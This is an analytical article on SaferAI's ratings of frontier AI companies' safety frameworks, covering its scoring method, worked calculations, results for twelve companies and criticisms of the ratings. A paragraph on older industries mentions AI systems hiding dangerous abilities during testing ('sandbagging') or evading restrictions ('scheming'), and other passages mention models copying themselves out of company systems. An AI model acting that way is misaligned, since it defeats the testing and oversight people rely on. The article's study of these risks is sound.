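# SaferAI's ratings of risk management at frontier AI companies

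## SaferAI, company safety frameworks and the first ratings of October 2024

SaferAI is a French nonprofit organisation that studies how companies manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Since October 2024 it has published ratings of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The ratings cover severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or people losing control of an AI system altogether. SaferAI's researchers rate each company on what it has published about its precautions, and do not test the models themselves. They score this material against the practice of older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, that have handled dangerous technology for decades.

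### The organisation

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. He had earlier co-founded EffiSciences, whose courses in responsible AI trained hundreds of people in France and elsewhere in Europe, according to *Siméon Campos*, a profile on the OECD's website. In July 2023 he published an article on the same site arguing that developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, called for unprecedented safety measures. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* reproduces a statement from the ratings website, in which SaferAI says it wants to make frontier AI safer through better risk management and to make the private companies that shape the technology more accountable. SaferAI adds that nobody yet knows how to manage AI risks properly and that the gap widens as models improve.

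When SaferAI sought money on Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, it had six people running its main lines of work and hoped to hire two machine-learning researchers. Malcolm Murray, the head of research, had more than ten years' experience in risk management and had been a managing vice-president at the research firm Gartner. James Gealy, who led the work on technical standards, had been an engineer in the aviation industry. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who awards grants through the platform, backed SaferAI and thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management. He also had reservations about its inexperienced leadership, its fast growth, and its taking on standards, ratings and policy advice all at once.

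Campos was still executive director in April 2025, when SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI, published *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025) on its website, but he now sits on the board. Henry Papadatos, who had worked on the ratings as managing director, is now executive director, according to the event announcement *Inside SaferAI*. The announcement divides SaferAI's work into risk modelling, frontier risk management, standards and policy. The people working on frontier risk management produce the ratings and also advise leading AI companies on putting safety frameworks into practice. This presumably gives SaferAI a better view of how companies work, but it creates a possible conflict of interest if SaferAI grades a company it advises.

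### Risk management in older industries

Risk management at a nuclear plant starts long before anything goes wrong. Engineers list the ways the reactor could fail, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure would be, and compare the result with a limit on acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and keep checking that they work.

The nuclear industry calls the numerical part of this probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the backup pump fails to start one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 100,000 years, and the operator can judge whether that is rare enough. SaferAI acknowledges that the industry's first estimates were poor. But experts who had to produce numbers also had to publish their methods, which outsiders could then criticise. The estimates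 improved as the industry worked with regulators.

Accidents also supplied much of the knowledge. Investigators traced a plane crash to its cause, regulators changed the rules, and later aircraft were safer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's later study of twelve companies, doubt that the AI industry can rely on learning this way. Some possible harms are global or irreversible and would leave no chance to try again. New capabilities can arrive abruptly, before anyone has built safeguards for them. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also hide a dangerous ability during testing ("sandbagging") or evade the restrictions on its use ("scheming"). Competition also pushes companies to put speed ahead of caution.

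These differences are a reason to plan further ahead than older industries did. They also make the comparison harder to apply. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from past records, but AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes to count, so SaferAI can adopt the nuclear industry's procedure more easily than its data.

### What a safety framework contains

The main documents SaferAI examines are safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

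Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) later put it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier versions defined capability levels and the safety and security measures required at each. Anthropic also committed to pausing development if it could not provide those measures.

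Such policies spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers voluntarily committed to publishing them. Twelve companies had done so by the time Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. The policies have much in common but also differ considerably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones, while xAI and Magic rely much more than most companies on numerical benchmarks.

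Stelling and colleagues set out what a safety framework should contain using a four-part model that Campos and others published in 2025. The model combines the practices of high-risk industries with those of AI companies.

A developer should start with risk identification, which means classifying the dangers it knows about, searching for ones nobody has thought of, and working out step by step how each could lead to harm.

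Risk analysis and evaluation depends on the risk tolerance, the most risk that the developer will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the developer needs measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator (KRI), such as a model's score on a test of biological knowledge, shows how dangerous the model has become. A key control indicator (KCI), such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, shows how well a safeguard works. The developer links the two with an if-then rule. For example, if a model scores above 60% on the biology test, its safeguards must stop 99.9% of dangerous requests. The developer must use risk modelling to show that these two thresholds keep the remaining risk within the tolerance, with some margin for surprises. A developer that cannot reach the required level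 of control should stop development or deployment until it can.

Risk treatment covers the safeguards. Containment measures are meant to prevent a model from being stolen or copying itself out of the company's systems. Deployment measures, such as filters and user monitoring, limit misuse. For models so capable that neither is enough, the developer needs assurance processes, which produce positive evidence that the model is safe.

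Risk governance settles who makes these decisions and who checks them. Without independent oversight, commercial pressure can wear down the rest.

### The first ratings

SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October 2024. It scored six companies' risk management from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). Chow (2024) reported the results for *TIME* in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral AI "very weak". Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.

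The method covered three areas and was simpler than SaferAI's current one, which has 65 weighted criteria. Any public document could count towards a grade. For risk identification, SaferAI assessed whether a company drew on existing research, looked for new threats with open-ended testing, and turned its findings into scenarios whose likelihood and severity it could estimate. For risk tolerance and analysis, it looked for a defined limit on risk, capability and safeguard thresholds that followed from that limit, and tests good enough to catch a model crossing a threshold. For risk mitigation, it looked for concrete safeguards and evidence that they would suffice. SaferAI left out internal governance because good governance improves a company's performance in the other areas, so a separate mark might have counted it twice, but it planned to revisit this choice in the next version.

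SaferAI based its ratings partly on the companies' procedures for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model to find its flaws. *TIME* first got this wrong and published a correction the same day, clarifying that SaferAI had assessed these procedures but had not done any red teaming itself. A company whose model behaves well could therefore still score badly if it said little about how it knows this.

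To some extent, the first ratings measured how much a company had written down. The clearest case is xAI, which scored zero. Campos told Chow that the company had barely published anything about risk management, and hoped that the grade would be "transitory" and that xAI would publish something within six months. (xAI did later publish a framework, one of those that METR compares.) The top three places also fit this pattern, since they went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies whose frameworks SaferAI had analysed in depth. Rating what companies publish is useful, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a precaution they have never heard of, but it gives weaker evidence of what companies do internally.

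SaferAI also criticized the three frameworks. It found that none of them referred explicitly to the literature on risk management, defined a risk tolerance, assessed risk quantitatively or even semi-quantitatively, or set out a systematic process for identifying risks. It called only grades above 4 "strong", and every company scored far lower.

The companies fell furthest short on risk tolerance, which SaferAI regarded as the most important part of the method. SaferAI argued that a developer cannot avoid choosing a tolerance. Anthropic promised to keep risks below acceptable levels without giving a figure for "acceptable". Suppose one person thinks the safeguards for a certain level of capability are too weak because a particular scenario could kill more than a million people, and another replies that the scenario has only about a 5% chance of happening. They must now decide whether 5% is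 acceptable. SaferAI defined risk as probability multiplied by severity, so the risk in this example is at least 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 50,000 expected deaths. A company that sets a capability threshold without doing this calculation has still accepted some such number, and nobody outside the company can challenge it.

SaferAI suspected that some developers were already making estimates of this kind privately but not publishing them because the numbers looked unserious. It feared that these estimates relied too heavily on a few experts and were too low because companies were racing each other. Publishing the numbers would help regulators, because setting a limit on risk would be easier than repeatedly rewriting technical thresholds. It would also let the public compare AI with other dangerous industries.

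The argument shows convincingly that developers already judge how much risk is acceptable, but it gives weaker support to the idea that anyone can yet quantify that risk reliably. SaferAI acknowledged that little public research linked AI capabilities to amounts of harm, and began its own project on AI-enabled cyberattacks to help fill the gap.

An early objection concerned the choice of companies. If people outside the leading developers can soon build or adapt models of similar power, good behaviour by the leaders only delays the harm by a few years. On this view, much of the risk from a company such as Meta comes from how much it helps open-source developers catch up, and a rating of the company's own precautions measures little of this.

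"Our ratings are here to fill a hole," Campos told Chow, while governments made no such assessments themselves. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate the AI industry, which gave this argument some force. Campos hoped that public grades would press companies to improve their internal processes and adopt principles from nuclear power, biosafety and aviation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in AI, endorsed the ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework." Bengio also hoped that the ratings would guarantee the safety of the companies' models, but ratings based on public documents could not do that.

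### Anthropic's revision two weeks later

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced the policy that much of its leading grade was based on. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced", with new capability thresholds and better procedures for judging whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said that it had learned from a year of using the old policy and that its basic commitment had not changed.

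Papadatos saw the new policy as a step backwards. Under the old policy, one trigger for stricter safeguards was early signs that a model could replicate itself, which Anthropic had defined as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. The new threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems, to roughly a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic would show that a model fell below this threshold when the need arose. Papadatos objected that a company can shift such a threshold as its models improve, and that Anthropic had likewise replaced specific safeguards with general objectives. Papadatos had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

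One reader of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared the worry, complaining that staff would now design evaluations as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with every incentive to deploy. The two versions differed less than Papadatos suggested, though. Another passage of the old policy suggested that the listed tasks were only illustrative, and the security requirements were vague in both versions. The threshold for AI research had clearly risen, but the one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had hardly changed.

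Anthropic has continued to revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Williams and Freund considered version 3.0, from February 2026, the most significant update up to that point. Anyone using a SaferAI grade has to check which version of a policy it refers to.

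## The 2025 method: 65 criteria and how a score is calculated

According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI released new ratings on 17 July 2025 that scored companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a four-part procedure that Campos, Papadatos and colleagues had set out a few months earlier in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The four parts (identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance) each count for a quarter of a company's score. Stelling and colleagues later wrote up the method and revised the results in 2026.

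### From a risk tolerance to a pause

Campos and colleagues would like developers to state their risk tolerance for a fixed period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in economic damage. When the severity cannot be quantified, they accept a description of the harm with a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

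They think regulators should set this limit, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. No regulator had set a limit for AI when they wrote, so they asked developers to publish their own limits and to justify any large difference from other industries' norms.

A developer can then divide its risk tolerance among different dangers. A company that wants a strong coding model might allot more of it to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. For each danger, the developer works out a pair of thresholds. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example using Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench (the KRI threshold), the developer must protect it to security level 3 on a published scale of how hard a model is to steal (the KCI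 threshold). The pair is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

Once a developer has fixed any two of risk tolerance, capability and safeguards, the third follows. A developer that wants a more capable model must therefore improve its safeguards or openly accept more risk. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers can mainly adjust capability. This is why the procedure can end in a pause in development.

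The numbers are supposed to come from risk modelling. Experts break an attack into steps and estimate how much a model would help with each. For instance, they might work out which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to make a criminal group ten percentage points more likely to get malware into an S&P 500 company. The developer would learn more from a test built from those tasks than from an ordinary benchmark, because each score would correspond to a specific amount of added risk.

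Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still hard to establish. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. A low score for risk analysis does not by itself show that a company has been careless.

The rest of the procedure supports this calculation. Developers have to look for dangers outside the known categories, because a new feature can make an old risk model wrong. For example, a model that learned little about pathogens in training might still help someone who gives it the right papers, once it can read very long documents. Developers also have to keep measuring both indicators during training, when they could already lose control of a model, and after release. They need a chief risk officer who doesn't make risk decisions but can challenge the senior managers who do, with a board committee and auditors as further checks. Campos and colleagues want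 companies to do most of the preparation before the final training run, when they still have time to strengthen security and are under less pressure to meet a release date.

### What SaferAI counts

SaferAI now scores only safety frameworks, though in 2024 it could credit a company for any public document. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a research paper or a model card (the report that accompanies a new model) may describe something the company did once. Counting every public document could also favour larger companies, because some companies publish far more than others, and model cards vary in detail even within one company.

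The change has a drawback. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but it scores 0% for finding unknown risks because its framework does not commit the company to looking for them. Stelling and colleagues argue that they cannot tell whether a practice described in an old paper has continued.

Because of the narrower scope, each score also applies to only one version of one document. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and left out version 3.0 and a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published that December. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader assessment of AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approach. It also reports that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical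 thresholds and genuinely independent audits. SaferAI's scores for the leading companies are therefore partly based on texts that the companies have since replaced.

Each criterion comes with a checklist, and SaferAI gives one of seven marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0% | The company does not mention the matter |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the matter |
| 25% | It gives limited information |
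| 50% | It describes a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It gives comprehensive detail of a mature practice |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because SaferAI wanted to separate silence from a passing mention.

A company that writes "we may consider" a precaution scores lower than one that writes "we will", because outsiders cannot hold a company to "may consider". For example, only OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 described a process for outsiders to verify their safeguards against misuse, but both left it optional and received 25%. On some criteria, a company can make up for weak promises by submitting to outside audits, because an auditor can check what it does.

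### One score worked through

Anthropic scored 26% for risk identification. This part has nine criteria in three groups: known risks (40% of the part), unknown risks (20%) and risk modelling (40%). The table gives Anthropic's marks and the highest mark among the twelve companies.

| Criterion | Weight in group | Anthropic | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks: covers those in the literature | 50% | 50% | 75% (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
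| Known risks: justifies leaving any out | 50% | 25% | 50% (OpenAI) |
| Unknown risks: searches internally | 70% | 0% | 10% (Amazon, G42, Nvidia) |
| Unknown risks: has outsiders search | 30% | 0% | 10% (Amazon) |
| Modelling: publishes its risk models | 40% | 25% | 50% (Meta, xAI) |
| Modelling method: defines it precisely | 70% of 40% | 25% | 50% (Meta) |
| Modelling method: uses red-teaming findings | 15% of 40% | 0% | 10% (Nvidia) |
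| Modelling method: puts the worst risks first | 15% of 40% | 25% | 75% (Cohere) |
| Modelling: has outsiders validate the models | 20% | 50% | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) |

The calculation takes a weighted average at each level:

- Known risks: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 25 = 37.5
- Unknown risks: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0
- Modelling method: 0.7 × 25 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.15 × 25 = 21.25
- Risk modelling: 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 21.25 + 0.2 × 50 = 28.5
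- Risk identification: 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4

SaferAI rounds this to 26%. As the part is worth a quarter of the total, it contributes 6.6 points to Anthropic's overall score.

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary framework that matched the best company on every criterion. Applying the same calculation to the highest marks gives 62.5 for known risks, 10 for unknown risks and 49.1 for risk modelling. The ceiling for risk identification is 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 49.1 = 46.6, or 47%. The ceilings for the other parts are 39% for risk analysis, 54% for risk treatment and 75% for governance, and the four average 54%.

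Stelling and colleagues take the ceiling as evidence that companies could do much better now, since at least one company has already made each of these commitments. The ceiling does show that a company can put such a commitment in writing. But on 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the leading developers. They note that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make ambitious promises easier to make. The calculation also uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so if SaferAI has been too generous to one company, the error tends to raise the ceiling.

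The ceiling is also not a measure of adequate risk management. It is only 10% for unknown risks, because no company describes a process for discovering new kinds of danger.

### Three marks for risk tolerance

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is the clearest example of how much judgement goes into a mark. To satisfy it, a company must have at least a qualitative risk tolerance for every risk, meaning it must clearly state the most risk it will accept in each area. It can do this by describing a scenario.

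Meta received 75%. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each area, including widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. xAI received 50%. It sets a limit for misuse of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberterrorist attack, but it does not define a tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind received 10%. It connects its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because its thresholds for them are still exploratory.

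Ranking Meta above xAI makes sense if coverage matters most, since Meta addresses every area and xAI does not. A reader who cares more about precision could reasonably put xAI first. One could also object that Meta has arguably not set a risk tolerance, because it names the harms it wants to avoid without saying what likelihood of them it would accept.

SaferAI assesses probabilities under a neighbouring criterion, where its scores are harder to defend. OpenAI received 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Meta received 10% for hoping that its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks. xAI received 0%, although it also gave figures for deaths and financial damage.

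These disagreements have little effect on the totals. Criterion 2.1.1.1 makes up about 2.3% of the overall score, so the 65-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind on it accounts for only about 1.5 points overall.

### Weaknesses of the method

SaferAI scores promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A company with careful staff but a thin framework would score lower than its practices deserve. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but argue that companies should publish the practices on their list anyway, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They also hope that independent audits and laws with fines will make companies' conduct match their frameworks.

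A company can also earn marks for a process that works badly. It might define a capability threshold precisely but set it too high to catch a dangerous model, or hire auditors who lack the necessary expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect such flaws, and say that detecting them would take internal documents and data on how well safeguards work. One criterion assesses quality indirectly by requiring a company to justify that its paired thresholds keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and no company scored above 50% on it.

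The weights are SaferAI's own judgment of what matters, and they affect the ranking. Setting a risk tolerance makes up less than 9% of the overall score, even though all the thresholds are supposed to follow from it. Governance makes up 25%, but was not part of the score in 2024. If SaferAI still left it out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. Anthropic comes first only because governance makes up more than roughly 19% of the total.

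SaferAI responds to doubts about its judgement by publishing how it reached each score. Several researchers reviewed the marks for consistency, and the study includes the weights, the checklists, and quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anyone who disagrees with a mark can change it and recalculate the score, which few company rankings allow.

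The published scores contain some mistakes. In the summary table, OpenAI leads on risk analysis with 28%, followed by Meta with 27%, but in the detailed table Meta leads with 30% and OpenAI has 25%. The difference comes from the criterion on pausing development. Both companies score 50% on it in the text, but in the detailed table Meta scores 75% and OpenAI 25%. The criterion makes up 13% of the risk analysis score, so a 25-point change moves a company's result by about three points.

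The detailed table also has an overall peer ceiling of 52% instead of 54%, apparently because it uses Meta's 30% in place of the 39% ceiling for risk analysis. Nvidia, Naver and Cohere each have a subtotal of 15% for their KRIs, which is impossible because the subtotal is a weighted average and none of them scored more than 10% on any criterion in that group. Each of these errors changes a company's overall score by less than a point. But Anthropic and OpenAI are only one point apart overall, and a gap that small is almost no evidence of which company has the better framework.

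## Results since July 2025, company responses and outside criticism

In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%, as *TIME* reported. SaferAI had rated twelve companies and, according to a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, found weak or very weak risk management at all of them. The scores had hardly moved by 2026, when Stelling and colleagues revised them:

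| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
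| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

A company at the median could triple its score by copying promises that other companies have already made.

The table leaves out companies that have no framework to score. Six companies that promised at Seoul to publish one, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had not done so. In 2024 SaferAI gave xAI a zero for publishing almost nothing, but it now omits companies that do the same. If SaferAI had given those six a zero, the median would be 13.5%.

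### Comparing 2025 with 2024

*TIME* reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, while xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) instead described the leading developers as generally improving.

Neither trend is reliable, because SaferAI changed its method between the ratings. Its researchers told *TIME* that the more detailed method explained some of the differences. Anthropic's 2024 score of 2.2 out of 5 converts to 44%, nine points above its 2025 score. But the new method added governance, Anthropic's best area, and without it the fall would look steeper. By the 2026 marks, Google DeepMind would score about 23% without governance, so adding it made that company's fall look worse.

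Basing the ratings only on frameworks also puts a company at a disadvantage if it publishes a lot of research but promises little. Campos described Google DeepMind to *TIME* in roughly those terms.

Some of Anthropic's fall came from its own decisions. Days before it released the Claude 4 models, Anthropic dropped a commitment to have protections against insider threats in place for models of that capability. Campos called this "very bad process". Campos also called Google's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure", but a score based only on the safety framework does not reflect such a failure. To find out how much of each fall came from the companies and how much from the method, someone would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 criteria.

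Scores since July 2025 are easier to compare because SaferAI has kept its criteria fixed, but small changes still mean little. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point by 2026, although Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the assessment. Evidently, SaferAI can change a score by a point when it re-marks an unchanged framework.

### The largest gaps

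Nine of the twelve companies score 0% on searching for unknown risks. The other three score at most 10%, for statements such as Nvidia's that it may test for "emerging risks". OpenAI used to promise more. In an early version of its Preparedness Framework, it described a dedicated programme for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

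Meta is a partial exception because it plans workshops to look for new dangers after releasing a model. But it starts the process of adding them to its risk models only once a model can help someone carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that don't search for new dangers may not notice one until it has caused harm.

The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, and the highest is OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" that a highly capable model is safe, but does not explain how. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches", and OpenAI lists ways a safe model would behave. Cohere explicitly excludes risks from autonomous models, arguing that studies of these risks lack mature methods and often lack clear theory.

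Stelling and colleagues accept that finding effective measures is still an open research problem, so the low scores partly reflect the state of the science. The scores also mean that if a company said it was ready for such a model, outsiders would have almost nothing to check the claim against.

In governance, the typical company is furthest behind the best practice, with a median of 20% and a peer ceiling of 75%. Nine companies score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They have much less to offer on who could stop a bad decision:

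- Anthropic alone describes an executive risk officer in detail, its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this person makes the risk decisions or challenges them.
- G42 alone has a dedicated risk committee of managers.
- OpenAI and Naver are the only companies to score above 25% for oversight by a board risk committee.
- Seven companies score 0% on internal audit.
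- All twelve score 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap exists because AI companies haven't adopted established practices, such as the risk officers and auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had. Risk analysis, which has the lowest ceiling at 39%, may instead need methods that nobody has invented yet.

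The scores for safeguards fit this explanation. Amazon scores 74% for protecting its models from theft, partly because it names the encryption standards it uses. No company scores above 40% on safeguards against misuse, where there is less established practice to draw on. The governance scores fit less well, since Microsoft and Amazon are large companies with established corporate governance but score only 25% and 21%. They may have the right structures but have left them out of their frameworks, or ordinary corporate governance may transfer to AI less easily than Stelling and colleagues hope.

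The claim that risk analysis lacks mature methods has better support. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list open questions about how to model these risks quantitatively. Papadatos and Murray co-wrote the paper, so SaferAI's own researchers regard the science behind some of their criteria as unfinished.

### Frameworks that became weaker

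xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "would" take various precautions, and in the final version it wrote that it "may". It had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now said only that it might give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's marks for outside verification, escalation and information sharing, and its overall score is now 16%, two points lower than in July 2025.

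xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, and a company is entitled to change a draft. But xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders cannot rule out the less flattering explanation.

Google DeepMind changed several parts of its Frontier Safety Framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. One threshold in version 2.0 concerned a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 instead uses "historical rates" as the comparison and gives no figure. Outsiders could try to work out whether progress had doubled, but they cannot settle whether an unspecified acceleration is "substantial". Google DeepMind also merged two cyberattack thresholds into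 one, dropped the names of three oversight councils, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

These changes lowered several marks, yet Google DeepMind's overall score was 20% in both July 2025 and 2026, so gains elsewhere or changes in SaferAI's marking must have roughly offset them. Google DeepMind also lost marks for its monitoring of safeguards, because it now writes that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary", where it previously wrote "will". It still has the highest mark of the twelve on that criterion, at 75%, and Stelling and colleagues quote the weakened sentence in support of that mark. The mark is generous for a method that is supposed to penalise discretionary language.

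Stelling and colleagues stress that a weaker document does not necessarily mean weaker precautions. A company might have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplified its public text while tightening its internal rules. They ask companies to publish a log of changes and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can distinguish these cases from actual reductions in precautions.

### Anthropic's version 3 and the case for flexibility

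In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's defence of the new policy for the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. A company that must stop work once a model crosses a line has a strong incentive to conclude that the model has not crossed it.

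The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that a company that sticks to fixed thresholds may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that the world may be no safer if that company stops while those rivals continue.

However, every company can reason this way. If one developer releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second can say that its own model adds little risk, and a third can say the same by pointing to the first two. Each may be right about its own contribution while the total risk keeps rising.

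Several companies already had provisions of this kind. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Even before version 3, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, but promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate if it did so. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that some newer policies make a company's response depend on what its competitors do.

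SaferAI's 2026 scores don't cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy, but the weights roughly indicate how much dropping the pause commitment would lower the company's score. The criterion on pausing makes up about 3.3% of the overall score. Anthropic received 50% on it for the older policy, so even a zero would lower its total by only 1.6 points. That would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, but it is a small penalty for dropping what many people saw as the point of the policy.

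The dispute is partly about what safety frameworks are for. A company that uses its framework to work out how to manage risks that nobody fully understands needs to be able to change its mind, and losing rating points for every "may" will push it towards promises it might regret. But regulators and the public need to know in advance what the company will do if they are supposed to hold it to its framework. Stelling and colleagues do not choose between these purposes, though they conclude that current frameworks suit the first better, while new laws are increasingly based on the second.

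### How companies have responded

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told *TIME* that SaferAI's study and a similar one by the Future of Life Institute "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". This is true of SaferAI's study, which by design covers only the framework. But the company did not answer Campos's more specific complaint that its policies contain few solid commitments. Anthropic did not immediately respond to *TIME*'s request for comment.

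It is hard to show that a rating has caused any company to change its framework. xAI and Meta, whose scores both rose, had promised at Seoul to publish frameworks before SaferAI rated anyone. xAI published its draft about four months after receiving a zero in October 2024, within the six months that Campos had hoped for, but it may have done so because of its earlier promise. SaferAI did directly influence G42, but as an adviser that helped write the company's framework.

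Stelling and colleagues expect the ratings to work through reputation. They write that companies often respond to public assessment, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Their evidence is thin, since none of the four works they cite is about AI companies, and one is a study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigerian schools, which must have been cited by mistake. They also acknowledge that public assessment could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

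### Other assessments

SaferAI's ranking of Meta just above Google DeepMind is unusual. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. The scorecard covers more than published frameworks. For example, Stein-Perlman (2025) rated companies on planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and that safety proves difficult. Google DeepMind received 26%, the highest mark of seven companies, and Meta received 0%. Meta also received 0% for sharing information about risks.

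Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments. Meta publishes concrete threat scenarios and receives 41% for risk modelling, while Google DeepMind, whose wording also leaves it more discretion, receives 13%. Their one-point gap between the two companies is too small to matter. The main disagreement is over how much credit Meta deserves for a fairly detailed framework when it does badly on Stein-Perlman's other measures.

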